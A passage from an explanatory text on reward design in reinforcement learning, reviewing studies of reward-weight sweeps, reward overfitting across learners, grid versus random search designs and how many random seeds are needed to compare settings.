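The best of 3,240 reward functions over a lifetime of 75,000 steps was [−0.05, −0.01, 1, 0.5]. It penalizes being hungry and thirsty slightly more than being only hungry, although F doesn't depend on thirst. Every reward function that beat the best one without thirst had an extra penalty of this kind, and the best size was 0.04. When the penalty was much larger, the agent drank so much that it ate too little. Reward functions that copied F directly, giving zero when the agent was hungry and a positive number when it wasn't, did very poorly. Singh and colleagues suspect that the agent explored too little because it never received a negative reward, which is also part of the likely explanation for the +5 pit.

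Petrowski and Gašić (2026), in *Exploration Through Introspection*, used the same framework for a much larger grid search. Their agent looks for food on a 7 × 7 grid. Its reward adds three weighted terms (the food itself, a comparison with what the agent expected and a comparison with a fixed aspiration level) and subtracts a fourth, a "pain" signal estimated from recent rewards. They report 312,130 reward functions for each of two environments, with 300 runs apiece. The lists of values in the paper give 31,213 different rewards, each combined with five learning rates and two exploration rates, so the search varied the learner's settings as well as the reward.

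When the food changed corners every 1,250 steps, the best agent rewarded only for food spent an average of 1,587 of its 5,000 steps at the food. With one version of the pain term added, the best agent spent 4,143. Petrowski and Gašić note that adding this version is close to subtracting a constant from the reward. In a task that never ends, subtracting a constant doesn't change the optimal policy, so most of the gain probably came from faster learning.

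### 5,196 rewards and several learners

A search of this kind finds the best reward for one learner or a small family of learners. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) asked whether that reward still works well when the learner changes. This matters because most designers choose rewards by trial and error with whatever algorithm they are using, as did 22 of the 24 practitioners in the paper's survey.

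They used 200-step episodes of Hungry Thirsty, with the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry as the task metric. Each of the four reward numbers could be 0, ±0.05, ±0.1, ±0.5 or ±1. They removed reward functions under which an agent would obviously do best to stay at the water, which left 5,196. For each remaining reward function, they trained ten Q-learning agents for 2,000 episodes in each learning context. The standard context had a discount factor of 0.99 and a learning rate of 0.05. The others had a discount factor of 0.8 or 0.5, or a learning rate of 0.25.

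Neural networks take too long to train for a search of that size. Training one agent took 3 to 11 minutes, so Booth and colleagues compared the algorithms on 107 rewards that human experts had written for the task. All 107 had the right optimal policy when food and water were close together. The researchers trained ten agents per reward for 5,000 episodes with each of four algorithms. Q-learning stores its value estimates in a table, DDQN trains a network to estimate the same values, and PPO and A2C train a network that outputs the probability of each action.

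Booth and colleagues define *reward overfitting* by comparing two rewards. Reward r₁ is overfit to a learning context if some other reward r₂ leads to a lower task metric in that context but a higher one on average over a wider range of contexts. For example, they retrained agents on selected rewards 1,000 more times, with these average scores summed over the 2,000 episodes:

| Reward | Discount 0.8 | Discount 0.99 | Average of the two |
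|---|---|---|---|
| [−1, −1, −1, 0.1] | 94,300 | 12,600 | 53,400 |
| [−0.05, 0, 0.05, 0.5] | 87,700 | 81,200 | 84,400 |

(These are the midpoints of the intervals the paper gives.) If these two contexts are the whole range, the upper reward is overfit to a discount factor of 0.8. Whether it counts as overfit depends on the range, so a designer who will never use 0.99 has no reason to care.

To see how common such reversals are, Booth and colleagues ranked all the rewards by score in each context and compared the rankings using *Kendall's tau*. Tau is calculated like the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, but from pairs of rewards instead of pairs of trajectories. It is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite ones and about 0 for unrelated ones.

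| Contexts compared | Rewards | Tau |
|---|---|---|
| Discount 0.99 and 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount 0.99 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Discount 0.8 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate 0.25 and 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| PPO and Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 |
| A2C and DDQN | 107 | −0.01 |
| PPO and DDQN | 107 | −0.04 |
| DDQN and Q-learning | 107 | −0.06 |
| A2C and Q-learning | 107 | −0.08 |

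These correlations are very low. At 0.07, if there are no ties, 53.5 per cent of pairs of reward functions are ranked in the same order in both contexts, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. The top reward function also differed in five of the six comparisons between algorithms. The exception was PPO and A2C, where the best of the 107 for both was the task metric itself, [0, 0, 1, 1].

### Slow learning or a wrong reward

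In the learning-rate row, tau between the two rankings was 0.11, even though the learning rate has no effect on which policy is optimal. If the scores depended only on which policy each reward makes optimal, the two rankings would be identical. The scores therefore also depend on how the agent learns, so they don't show that most of these rewards are misspecified and succeed only under a particular learner.

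This is because the score adds up the metric over all of training. Suppose two rewards both lead to agents that eat 60 times per episode, but in 2,000 episodes of training, one agent reaches that level after 200 episodes and the other after 1,500. If they eat nothing before that, their scores are 108,000 and 30,000, although the trained agents are equally good. This score suits someone whose robot has to do useful work while it learns, but for someone who will only use the finished agent, it mixes how quickly the agent learned with how well it performs after training.

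The task's rules make it possible to separate them for some rewards. The scores come from the paper, but the following analysis does not. Adding a constant to all four numbers shifts every policy's return equally, because every episode lasts 200 steps. After a successful meal, the agent is thirsty on the next step with probability 0.1 regardless of what it does, so a meal yields an average reward of 0.1c + 0.9d. If a = b and this average is greater than a, the reward is therefore equivalent to a fixed bonus per meal, and it has the same optimal policy as the task metric at the same discount factor.

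The appendix reports results for eleven such rewards, each re-run 1,000 times in the standard context. The table orders them by the size of the meal bonus relative to the penalty for a hungry step.

| Reward | Meal bonus ÷ hunger penalty | Meals per training episode |
|---|---|---|
| [−1, −1, 0.5, −0.5] | 0.60 | 2.6 |
| [−0.5, −0.5, −0.1, −0.05] | 0.89 | 4.3 |
| [−1, −1, −1, 0.1] | 0.99 | 6.3 |
| [−1, −1, 0.1, 0.1] | 1.10 | 8.8 |
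| [−0.5, −0.5, 0, 0.1] | 1.18 | 11.2 |
| [−1, −1, 0, 1] | 1.90 | 30.0 |
| [−1, −1, 0.1, 1] | 1.91 | 30.4 |
| [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0] | 2.00 | 36.0 |
| [−0.1, −0.1, 1, 0.05] | 2.45 | 43.7 |
| [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5] | 11 | 49.0 |
| [−0.05, −0.05, 0, 1] | 19 | 46.6 |

The same behaviour is optimal under all eleven reward functions, so the low scores are learning failures. Scores range from under 3 meals to 49 and rise with the ratio until the last row.

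The discount factor probably explains most of this. An agent that received −1 on every step forever would have a return of −1/(1 − γ), which is −100 at 0.99 and −5 at 0.8. If the table starts near zero, the estimates must fall to that level before they settle. Each round of updates closes a fraction α(1 − γ) of the remaining gap, or 0.05 per cent at 0.99 and 1 per cent at 0.8. Even on a 4 × 4 grid, which Booth and colleagues also used, the table has 384 entries, so 400,000 training steps allow an average of about 1,040 updates per entry. That closes about 40 per cent of the gap at 0.99 and practically all of it at 0.8. Until the estimates settle, the moves the agent has tried least look best, so it keeps wandering unless the meal bonus is large enough to stand out against the drift in the estimates.

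If so, the differences should shrink at lower discount factors, and they do. The appendix has seven re-runs of rewards from the table, each with a discount factor of 0.8 or 0.5. All seven average between 46 and 54 meals per episode, including 47 for [−1, −1, −1, 0.1] at 0.8. These rewards are not a random sample, since most were picked because they had done well at these discount factors, but the averages come from new runs.

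Some reversals are not learning failures. With the reward [−0.05, −0.1, 1, 0.5], agents average 50 meals per episode at a discount factor of 0.99 and 5 at 0.5. Because b is lower than a, a hungry agent loses 0.05 per step by not being thirsty, and it recovers the loss only when it eats. Suppose an agent has just drunk and is three steps from the food, the shortest distance in any layout. At 0.5, the walk lowers the return by 0.087 on average and the meals at the end add 0.050, so the optimal policy is to stay thirsty and hungry. At 0.99, the walk lowers the return by 0.17 and the meals add 3.9. The reward is misspecified at 0.5, and more training would not help.

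Booth and colleagues acknowledge that the discount factor is formally part of the problem, not the learner, but they treat it as a hyperparameter because designers choose it to make learning work. This fairly describes practice, but it means that the first three rows of the tau table mix changes in the optimal policy with changes in learning, while the learning-rate row reflects only changes in learning.

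The size of the rewards alone can affect performance when the algorithm uses a neural network. The reward [−0.5, −0.5, 10, 10] is the task metric multiplied by 10.5, minus a constant. It scored about 300,000 with tabular Q-learning but about 60,000 with A2C, even though A2C did best of all with the unscaled metric.

### How much of the disagreement is chance

Averages of ten runs are noisy, and noise lowers tau even between two contexts that would rank the rewards identically after infinitely many runs. For example, the reward [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1] averaged 232,055 with DDQN and 107 with A2C in the first ten runs, but about 139,000 and 15,000 in 30 fresh runs. The gap is real but roughly half as large as it first seemed. Selection bias would produce this kind of drop, because the example stood out for the size of its gap.

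Selection bias also affected the winners. At a discount factor of 0.8, the best of the 5,196 rewards over ten runs each was [−0.05, 0, 0.05, 0.5]. In the 1,000 re-runs at 0.8, it averaged 87,700, while [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5], the winner at 0.99, averaged 107,300. The 0.99 winner also slightly outscored the 0.5 winner in re-runs at 0.5. Booth and colleagues made 18 such comparisons to check that the best reward depends on the context, and the other 16 came out as they expected. Because the 0.99 winner beat the original winners at both other discount factors, the evidence that each discount factor needs its own reward is weaker than the different winners suggest.

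Noise probably exaggerates the disagreement between the two learning rates without being its main cause. For scores that follow a bell curve, tau equals (2/π) arcsin(r), where r is the ordinary correlation. If the true rankings at the two learning rates were identical, noise would have to lower r to 0.17 to produce a tau of 0.11, which means chance would account for 83 per cent of the variance in the ten-run averages. That much noise seems unlikely given real differences as large as those between 3 and 49 meals.

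Ranking all 5,196 rewards twice in the same context, with different seeds, would show directly how much the rankings vary by chance. A tau of 0.9 between the two rankings would mean that the disagreement behind the tau of 0.11 between learning rates is almost entirely real, while a tau of 0.2 would mean that much of it is chance. The appendix repeats only selected rewards. The published data may allow a less direct check, because the grid contains rewards that differ only in scale, such as [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5] and [−0.1, −0.1, 1, 1]. A tabular Q-learner whose table starts at zero behaves identically under both, apart from chance, so the differences within such pairs would measure the noise.

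The 107 expert-written rewards had all passed a test of their optimal policy in the easy layouts, and candidates are harder to rank consistently once the worst have been removed. Booth and colleagues also name their reliance on a single domain as a limitation. Hungry Thirsty has a clear task metric and a reward with only four numbers, and the correlations might be quite different in a task with neither.

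### Tuning the reward and the learner together

If the best reward depends on the learner, tuning one while holding the other fixed may miss the best combination, so Booth and colleagues suggest searching over both together. The two earlier searches partly did this. Singh and colleagues scored each reward at the best learning and exploration rates they tried for it, and Petrowski and Gašić included both rates in their grid.

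Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape*, tested the idea on larger tasks. They first mapped how hyperparameters and reward weights interact in LunarLander, a simulated landing task, with PPO as the algorithm. For each map, they paired one hyperparameter with one reward weight, tried 100 values of each and trained ten agents on every combination, for a total of 100,000 training runs. The best weight on distance from the landing pad changed strongly with the hyperparameters. The best weight on velocity changed less, and the best weight on tilting hardly changed at all. Some ranges of the weights gave poor results at every value of the hyperparameter. In those ranges the reward itself is more likely to be the cause, although the hyperparameters that were held fixed could also be responsible.

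A full grid over every weight and hyperparameter would take far too much compute, so Dierkes and colleagues used an automatic search method called DEHB. It gives many settings a short training run, then trains the promising ones for three times as long, and the best of those for three times as long again. It also combines good settings to produce new ones. Dierkes and colleagues scored each setting by the task metric, averaged over three seeds. The whole search used as much compute as 133 full training runs with PPO, or 80 with SAC, an algorithm that adds a bonus for randomness to the reward. They repeated each search five times and evaluated the best setting from each on ten new seeds.

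The table shows median results when the search tuned the reward weights alone, the hyperparameters alone, or both. The score is landing time for LunarLander, distance for Ant and Humanoid (two simulated walking robots), and dirt removed for Wipe (a robot arm cleaning a table).

| Task and algorithm | Defaults | Weights only | Hyperparameters only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander, PPO (lower is better) | 273 | 287 | 265 | 234 |
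| LunarLander, SAC (lower is better) | 208 | 175 | 194 | 177 |
| Ant, PPO | 6,785 | 6,706 | 8,111 | 8,049 |
| Humanoid, PPO | 4,196 | 4,464 | 4,826 | 5,433 |
| Humanoid, SAC | 3,273 | 5,284 | 4,881 | 6,033 |
| Wipe, SAC | 101 | 108 | 132 | 136 |

Joint tuning helped most on Humanoid. On Ant with PPO, tuning only the hyperparameters did slightly better, which Dierkes and colleagues call the only outlier. The joint search had many more parameters to tune on the same budget, but with SAC it usually caught up with the better of the two separate searches after about a third of its steps. Choosing the reward weights at random while DEHB tuned the hyperparameters sometimes came close to joint tuning, scoring 134 on Wipe and 5,913 on Humanoid with SAC. On those tasks, much of the benefit seems to come from simply varying the weights.

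They also scored settings by the average task metric minus its standard deviation across episodes, to favour consistent agents. For Humanoid with SAC, this cut the variation between episodes from 12 per cent of the average to 1 per cent, and the median distance rose slightly, to 6,103.

Joint tuning finds a good agent, but it is a poor test for misspecification. The search may select a reward whose optimal policy is bad because the learner happened to behave well when training stopped. The reward may also be overfit in the sense defined above, working well for one learner and few others. Booth and colleagues propose that designers define the reward twice, once to state the task and once as a hyperparameter that helps a particular algorithm learn. Designers can then tune the second version freely and use the first to compare algorithms.

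## Arm reaching and brain-computer interfaces: one weight at a time or a full grid

When an agent takes days to train, a researcher can test only a few dozen settings, and the choice of settings limits what the sweep can reveal. Of two applied studies, one changed three reward weights one at a time, and the other trained agents at every combination of five values for each of three reward parameters.

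### A simulated arm

Selder, Kristensson and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction*, trained a simulated human arm with 26 muscles to use buttons and other controls. Interface designers use such models to predict how people will move. The agent controls the muscles, and its reward at each step is

r = w_bonus · f_bonus − w_distance · f_distance − w_effort · f_effort

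The bonus feature is 1 when the arm reaches a goal state and 0 otherwise. The distance feature grows with the gap between the index finger and the target. Selder and colleagues compared four models of effort. DC penalises strong muscle signals. CTC adds a penalty on rapid changes in joint torque, and JAC adds one on joint acceleration. EJK combines muscle signals, jerk (the change in acceleration) and mechanical work.

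The main tasks were choice reaction, pointing and tracking. In choice reaction, the arm has four seconds to press whichever of four buttons matches the colour on a display. In pointing, it must hold its fingertip inside a sphere for half a second, and in tracking it must follow a moving sphere for ten seconds. The task metrics were success rate and completion time for the first two, and distance and time inside the sphere for tracking.

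Each training run took 12 to 72 hours, and the study needed more than 500 runs. Selder and colleagues began with seven runs per setting on the choice reaction task. Results varied little between runs for most settings, so they cut this to three, or to one for rewards without a distance term. They made these cuts mainly where performance was low, so some of the failures are based on very few runs.

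For the sweep they started from a bonus weight of 8 and weights of 1 on distance and effort, then changed one weight at a time. These are the results for choice reaction:

| Weight varied | Values | Where agents fail |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus | 0, 0.25, 0.5, 8, 50, 100 | At 0 and 0.25 the finger approaches the buttons but rarely presses them |
| Distance | 0.1, 0.2, 1, 5, 10 | JAC may fail at 0.2 and below, CTC at 1 and below |
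| Effort | 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 | Success tends to fall from about 2 upwards, depending on the model; above 10, agents with JAC, CTC or EJK press at most the nearest button |

Without an effort term, every bonus weight from 0.5 to 100 gave 100 per cent success, although training took 12 million steps to converge with a weight of 8 and 24 million with a weight of 100. Selder and colleagues conclude that designers don't need to find one precise set of weights, provided they balance effort against distance.

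Tracking gave a different result for the bonus. Weights from 0.125 to 1 worked well, but at 8 the arm followed the sphere less accurately than with no bonus. Selder and colleagues suspect that the bonus adds up to too much because the agent can collect it at every step, but that can't be the whole explanation. Raising the weight on a bonus while leaving the other weights alone cannot lower the optimal policy's bonus total, just as raising the weight on the vacuum cleaner's penalty cannot increase the amount penalized. In tracking, the bonus total is the time spent inside the sphere, apart from discounting. An optimal agent would therefore stay inside at least as long with a weight of 8 as with no bonus, so the drop in accuracy points to learning or chance rather than to the behavior that maximizes the reward.

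### What one weight at a time misses

A sweep that varies three weights one at a time, trying n₁, n₂ and n₃ values, needs n₁ + n₂ + n₃ − 2 settings, because the three lists share the starting point. A full grid needs n₁ × n₂ × n₃. With the values in the table, the one-at-a-time sweep needs 18 settings for each effort model and the grid needs 270. At three runs per setting on a single workstation, the 18 settings would take 27 to 162 days, and the grid 1.1 to 6.7 years.

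Varying one weight at a time cannot detect *interactions*, where the effect of one weight depends on the value of another. Box (1989), in *Do Interactions Matter?*, illustrates this with a rabbit hutch. A doe alone produces no young, and neither does a buck alone, but the two together produce eight. Box also describes an experiment in which the bearing manufacturer SKF tested two levels of three factors in all eight combinations. Raising two of the factors together, the heat treatment of the inner ring and the closeness of fit of the outer one, made bearings last five times as long. Companies had made such bearings for decades, and Box thinks they missed the improvement because most engineers changed one factor at a time.

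Selder and colleagues found the same pattern when they switched whole terms on and off, before they varied the weights. These are their results without an effort term:

| Task and measure | Bonus only | Distance only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice reaction, success | below 25% | below 25% | near-perfect |
| Pointing, success | below 25% | below 25% | at least 90% |
| Driving a toy car by joystick, success | 0% | 40% | 100% |
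| Typing, character errors | above 75% | above 75% | at most 10% |

An experimenter who started with neither term and added each one separately would have concluded that neither helped much with pressing buttons.

The two terms also fail for different reasons when used alone. With only the bonus, the arm learned to press the green button and little else, even at a higher bonus weight. An agent that pressed all four buttons would have received more reward at either weight, so this is a learning failure. With only the distance term, the arm touched the buttons from the side. That term doesn't reward pressing a button once the finger has reached it, so the reward is more likely the cause.

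Because only the ratios between weights matter, the weight sweep covers more combinations than it seems to. Cutting the distance weight from 1 to 0.1 is equivalent to raising both the bonus and the effort weight tenfold. The sweep therefore includes a large effort weight with a large bonus, but not with a small one. With DC, a bonus of 0.5 works at an effort weight of 1, and large effort weights do little harm at a bonus of 8. A bonus of 0.5 with an effort weight of 10 might still make it optimal for the arm to hang still, but no run used that combination. A few runs at combinations like this would take far less compute than the other 252 settings of the grid.

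How much the omission matters also depends on the purpose of the sweep. In *A role for "one-factor-at-a-time" experimentation in parameter design*, Frey, Engelhardt and Greitzer used data from 27 full factorial experiments to compare an adaptive version of the method with designs that vary several factors together. They judged each plan by how much it improved the system, and mapped how the expected improvement varied with experimental error and the strength of the interactions. A designer who only wants a better robot can judge a sweep the same way. Someone testing for a misspecified reward needs to know where the behaviour changes, and a plan that finds a good setting may never test settings near those changes.

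### A grid of 125 rewards

Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) were able to test a full grid of reward settings in *Learning Dynamic Neural Evidence Representations for Time-Adaptive Brain-Computer Interfaces*. Their system uses electrical activity recorded from a person's scalp to identify which of several commands the person has in mind. A longer recording gives a more reliable answer but makes the person wait. A reinforcement-learning agent starts with half a second of signal, then repeatedly chooses between answering and recording another quarter of a second, up to four seconds in total. It receives −0.03 for each extension, 0.6 for a correct answer and −0.4 for a wrong one.

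The task metric is the *information transfer rate*, in bits per minute:

ITR = [log₂N + P log₂P + (1 − P) log₂((1 − P)/(N − 1))] × 60/T

N is the number of possible commands, P the share of correct answers and T the average recording time in seconds. The part in square brackets is the information in one answer, and 60/T is the number of answers per minute.

Cao and colleagues varied the extension penalty from −0.01 to −0.05, the reward for a correct answer from 0.2 to 1.0 and the penalty for a wrong one from −0.2 to −1.0. They took five evenly spaced values of each and tested all 125 combinations. They plotted the results as three surfaces, each showing two of the parameters and averaging over the five values of the third. On a dataset of responses to visual stimuli, the averages ranged from 129.56 to 135.99 bits per minute. With EEGNet, the next-best method of interpreting the signal, they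 ranged from 110.86 to 119.41. Cao and colleagues conclude that their system is robust to moderate changes in the reward and remains better than EEGNet across the rewards they tested.

These ranges describe averages of five settings, not single settings. The following table, with invented success rates, shows what such averages can hide:

| Values of the two plotted weights | Third weight = 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
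|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pair | 90 | 91 | 90 | 89 | 90 | 90 |
| Second pair | 97 | 97 | 98 | 97 | 56 | 89 |
| Third pair | 91 | 90 | 92 | 91 | 91 | 91 |

A plot of the averages would look flat and would not show the 56. The published range allows a gap of this kind. If 124 of the 125 settings scored 135.99 and the last one scored 103.8, the averages would match the published range of 129.56 to 135.99, but that one setting would be worse than every average for EEGNet. Nothing in the paper suggests that this happened, but the averages can't rule it out. Plotting the lowest of the five scores beside their average would show whether it did, without any more training.

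The reward also has fewer dimensions than the grid. The following calculation, which is not in the paper, ignores discounting (the discount factor is 0.99) and assumes that every trial ends in an answer that the reward scores. An agent that extends n times on average and answers correctly with probability p then has the return

r_wrong + p(r_correct − r_wrong) − n|r_E|

where r_E is the reward for an extension. The first term is the same for every policy, so the best policy depends only on k = (r_correct − r_wrong)/|r_E|. An extension is worth its cost if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 1/k. At the default rewards k is about 33, so a quarter of a second must add at least 3 percentage points. Over the whole grid k runs from 8 to 200, and the required gain falls from 12.5 points to half a point.

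The 125 settings give only 32 different values of k. Averaging over the extension penalty mixes settings whose k differs by a factor of five, which smooths out much of the variation that the surface should show. Plotting all 125 scores against k would avoid this averaging. Any differences in score among settings with the same k would come from the scale of the rewards, discounting or run-to-run noise.

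### Spacing and random settings

Evenly spaced values cover the low end of a wide range poorly. Five such values from 0.01 to 1 are 0.01, 0.26, 0.51, 0.75 and 1, with nothing between 0.01 and 0.26. Logarithmic spacing multiplies by the same factor each time and gives 0.01, 0.032, 0.1, 0.32 and 1. The nine effort weights in the arm study are spaced roughly logarithmically and cover a 400-fold range, while the five extension penalties in the brain-computer study cover a fivefold range. A logarithmic scale doesn't include zero, so the experimenter has to add a weight of zero separately.

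A random design draws every weight independently for each setting. Bergstra and Bengio (2012), in *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, explain why this often finds good settings faster than a grid. Suppose only one of two parameters affects the score. A three-by-three grid tests three values of that parameter in nine runs, while nine random settings test nine. The advantage grows with the number of parameters. In an example from *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), with 60 runs and six parameters, a grid can test only about two values of each parameter, while a random design tests 60.

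Bergstra and Bengio tuned neural networks with seven hyperparameters on eight image datasets. Eight random trials did as well as or better than grid searches that averaged 100 trials. On each dataset, between one and four hyperparameters mattered, always including the learning rate. The others varied by dataset, so nobody could have picked the right small grid in advance. For hyperparameters with a wide range, such as the learning rate, Bergstra and Bengio drew values evenly on a logarithmic scale.

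The same argument applies to the brain-computer study, where the quantity that matters is k, which combines all three parameters. Choosing 125 settings at random would almost certainly give 125 different values of k instead of 32.

Random designs are less convenient for diagnosis because two random settings usually differ in every weight, so comparing them doesn't show which weight caused a change. *Machine Learning in Epidemiology* (2026) lists this difficulty of interpretation among the drawbacks of random search. Bergstra and Bengio dealt with it by fitting a statistical model to all the runs to estimate how sensitive the score was to each hyperparameter.

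A random design can also miss a small region. If bad behaviour occupies a fraction v of the space, T random settings all miss it with probability (1 − v)^T. For v = 1/125 and T = 125, this probability is 37 per cent. *Hyperparameter Optimization* (2021) notes that an experimenter can add more random settings later, whereas a grid is harder to refine.

For one or two weights, a logarithmic grid is usually the better test, and Bergstra and Bengio call grids reliable in that case. With five or six weights, a useful grid requires too many runs, so random settings are a sensible first pass, followed by small grids around any sudden change.

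### What a flat result supports

A flat result is good evidence that the reported metric doesn't depend on precise weights within the range tried. The evidence is stronger when the range changes the reward more. *AirNav* (2026), a study of drones that navigate by written instructions, tried weights of 0.5, 1 and 2 on two reward terms. Success varied by no more than 1.5 percentage points across the nine settings, and the paper concludes that the method doesn't need precise weights. But, as in the vacuum cleaner's three-by-three grid, the nine settings give only five ratios between the two weights, from 1/4 to 4. The remaining reward terms, which stayed fixed, had comparatively small effects in an earlier test.

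How much a spread matters also depends on how much of the score the agent controls. In the brain-computer study, the spread of 6.4 bits per minute is about 5 per cent of the total. But the same signal decoder reached 104.42 bits per minute without an agent, using the best fixed recording time. At the default rewards, the agent raised this to 134.24, so the spread is roughly a fifth of the agent's contribution of about 30.

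An agent's behaviour can change while its transfer rate stays the same. With six commands, an answer that is right 90 per cent of the time carries 1.88 bits, and one that is right 70 per cent of the time carries 1.01. An agent that is 90 per cent accurate and takes 1.87 seconds therefore has the same transfer rate as one that is 70 per cent accurate and takes 1 second. A sweep could move from one to the other with no change in the transfer-rate surface, although someone steering a wheelchair would notice the difference.

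In Cao and colleagues' test with ten volunteers, transfer rate favoured the less accurate of two fixed recording times, which may not be what a user wants. Recording for 1.5 seconds gave 70.33 per cent accuracy and 45.45 bits per minute, while 3 seconds gave 91.67 per cent and 40.47 bits per minute. Their adaptive agent had a higher transfer rate than either, with 90.33 per cent accuracy after an average of 1.8 seconds. But a designer who scores a sweep only by transfer rate can't see whether a new reward has kept that accuracy.

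In the arm study, Selder and colleagues wanted movements that a person might plausibly make. Without an effort term, some agents with near-perfect success rates pressed the red button with the back of the hand or the base of the index finger, often after several attempts. These presses still counted as successes. The extra attempts sometimes showed up in completion times, but the researchers discovered the odd technique by watching videos of the trained arm.

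## Convection control: how many seeds a comparison of settings needs

A sweep that covers the right settings can still mislead if results vary more between runs at the same setting than between settings. Cavallazzi, Pérez Cuadrado and Pinelli (2026) measured both kinds of variation in *Deep reinforcement learning with spatial and temporal awareness for active boundary control*. Their agents control a simulated layer of fluid with a hot floor and a cold ceiling. Warm fluid rises and cool fluid sinks, forming rolls that carry heat upwards. The task metric is the *Nusselt number*, the heat that crosses the layer divided by the heat that conduction alone would carry. The aim is to lower it from about 2.48, its value without control.

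Ten agents share a policy, and each warms or cools one segment of the floor. Their reward is a constant minus the Nusselt number, with a tiny adjustment for each agent's own segment. To discourage erratic heating, the researchers added penalties to the objective that trains the policy network. One penalises *roughness*, the average squared difference between neighbouring segments, and another penalises *jitter*, the average squared change from one action to the next. A sweep over the penalty weights raises the same statistical questions as a reward sweep, even though the penalties are not part of the reward.

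Cavallazzi and colleagues multiplied and divided each of the two weights by ten. They trained three agents' worth of seeds at the default weights and one at each altered setting, which makes seven runs:

| Setting | Runs | Nusselt number | Roughness | Jitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default weights | 3 | 1.834 to 2.111 | 0.568 to 0.687 | 0.012 to 0.067 |
| Roughness weight ÷ 10 | 1 | 1.879 | 0.729 | 0.067 |
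| Roughness weight × 10 | 1 | 1.904 | 0.245 | 0.022 |
| Jitter weight ÷ 10 | 1 | 1.914 | 0.582 | 0.022 |
| Jitter weight × 10 | 1 | 1.851 | 0.655 | 0.024 |

One of the default runs, with a Nusselt number of 1.865 and a roughness of 0.580, is also the midpoint of both sweeps. The Nusselt number ranges from 1.851 to 1.914 across the two sweeps, a much narrower range than across the three default seeds.

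### What seven runs can resolve

The roughness weight clearly affects roughness, which falls from 0.729 to 0.580 to 0.245 as the weight rises a hundredfold. The three default runs have an average roughness of 0.612 and a standard deviation of 0.066. I used these figures for an approximate calculation that is not in the paper. If roughness follows a bell curve across runs, a fourth default run would land between 0.29 and 0.94 with 95 per cent probability. The interval is wide because three runs give a poor estimate of the spread. The 0.245 lies outside it, so the design can distinguish the effect of raising the weight from chance. It can't do the same for lowering the weight, because 0.729 lies inside the interval.

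As the jitter weight increases, the jitter goes from 0.022 to 0.067 and back to 0.024, all within the range of the default seeds. Cavallazzi and colleagues say their design does not resolve this effect. As with the vacuum cleaner's knocks, a heavier penalty should not make the best policy incur more of what it penalises, so the rise to 0.067 must come from chance or imperfect learning.

They also conclude that the Nusselt number is insensitive to both weights over the whole range, because changing either one tenfold affects it less than changing the seed. The comparison with the seeds is correct, but seven runs can't establish insensitivity. By the same calculation as for roughness, a fourth default run could have a Nusselt number anywhere from 1.18 to 2.69. That interval includes 2.48, the value without any control, so even a setting at which the agents achieved nothing would have looked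 no different from the default.

Six of the seven runs lie between 1.834 and 1.914, and the seventh is at 2.111. Perhaps most runs end up near 1.87 and a few go wrong. If so, the weights could affect how often runs go wrong. One run per setting can't show this, because a setting at which half of all runs go wrong still produces a good run half the time.

### Why identical runs differ

Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, compare the two main causes of variation between agents to nature and nurture. Agents usually start with random network weights, so they differ before they have seen any data. Each agent then meets different chance events and tries different actions. The differences can build up because each agent generates its own training data, and the quality of that data depends on what the agent has already learned.

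A seed fixes most of this randomness, but Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) point out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* that graphics processors and machine-learning software can introduce randomness even when the seed is fixed. They also argue that fixing the seed makes one result easier to repeat but doesn't show whether an algorithm would do well with other seeds.

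Scoring a trained agent also adds noise. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) compares agents with and without memory in randomly generated gridworlds, and measures separately how much noise comes from seeds, test maps and repeated evaluations. Agents trained from different seeds really did differ in final success, so testing the same agents more often would not remove that variation. With 64 test maps, estimating the gap between the two kinds of agent to within 5 percentage points took 21 seeds if the claim covered only those maps, and 178 if it extended to new ones. The number of maps limited the broader claim, so adding maps would help it more than adding seeds.

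Scores often don't follow a bell curve. For *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) trained 100 agents with PPO and 100 with SAC on each of 59 simulated control tasks. Only about 32 per cent of the sets of scores were compatible with a bell curve. The others were skewed or had two peaks. On one pendulum task, about 30 per cent of PPO runs failed, and their scores fell outside the usual band of one standard deviation around the mean. Tanaka and Mahmood recommend reporting the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile. This suits a study with 100 runs, but with five runs the 5th percentile is little more than the worst score.

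Small samples are especially misleading when scores cluster around two values. In *RLDISCOVER* (2026), which uses a language model to evolve learning algorithms, one evolved algorithm either solved a car-driving task with a score of about −130 or failed with a score of exactly −200. Three seeds averaged −178.6 because two of them failed, while ten seeds averaged −144.9, with eight successes. If one run in five fails, three seeds will include at least two failures about 10 per cent of the time.

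### Two groups of runs from the same algorithm

Researchers began to document the problem in deep reinforcement learning in 2017. *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017) notes that several published codebases included a routine that searched for the best random seed. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained ten agents to run in a simulation called HalfCheetah, using the same algorithm (TRPO) and hyperparameters and changing only the seed. When they split the ten runs into two groups of five, the average learning curves looked like those of two different algorithms. A t-test, averaged over training, gave p = 0.0016.

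The *p-value* is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if there is no true difference. By convention, researchers call a result *significant* if p is below 0.05, so when there is no true difference, one comparison in twenty gives a false alarm. A single striking split shows that false alarms happen, but not how often.

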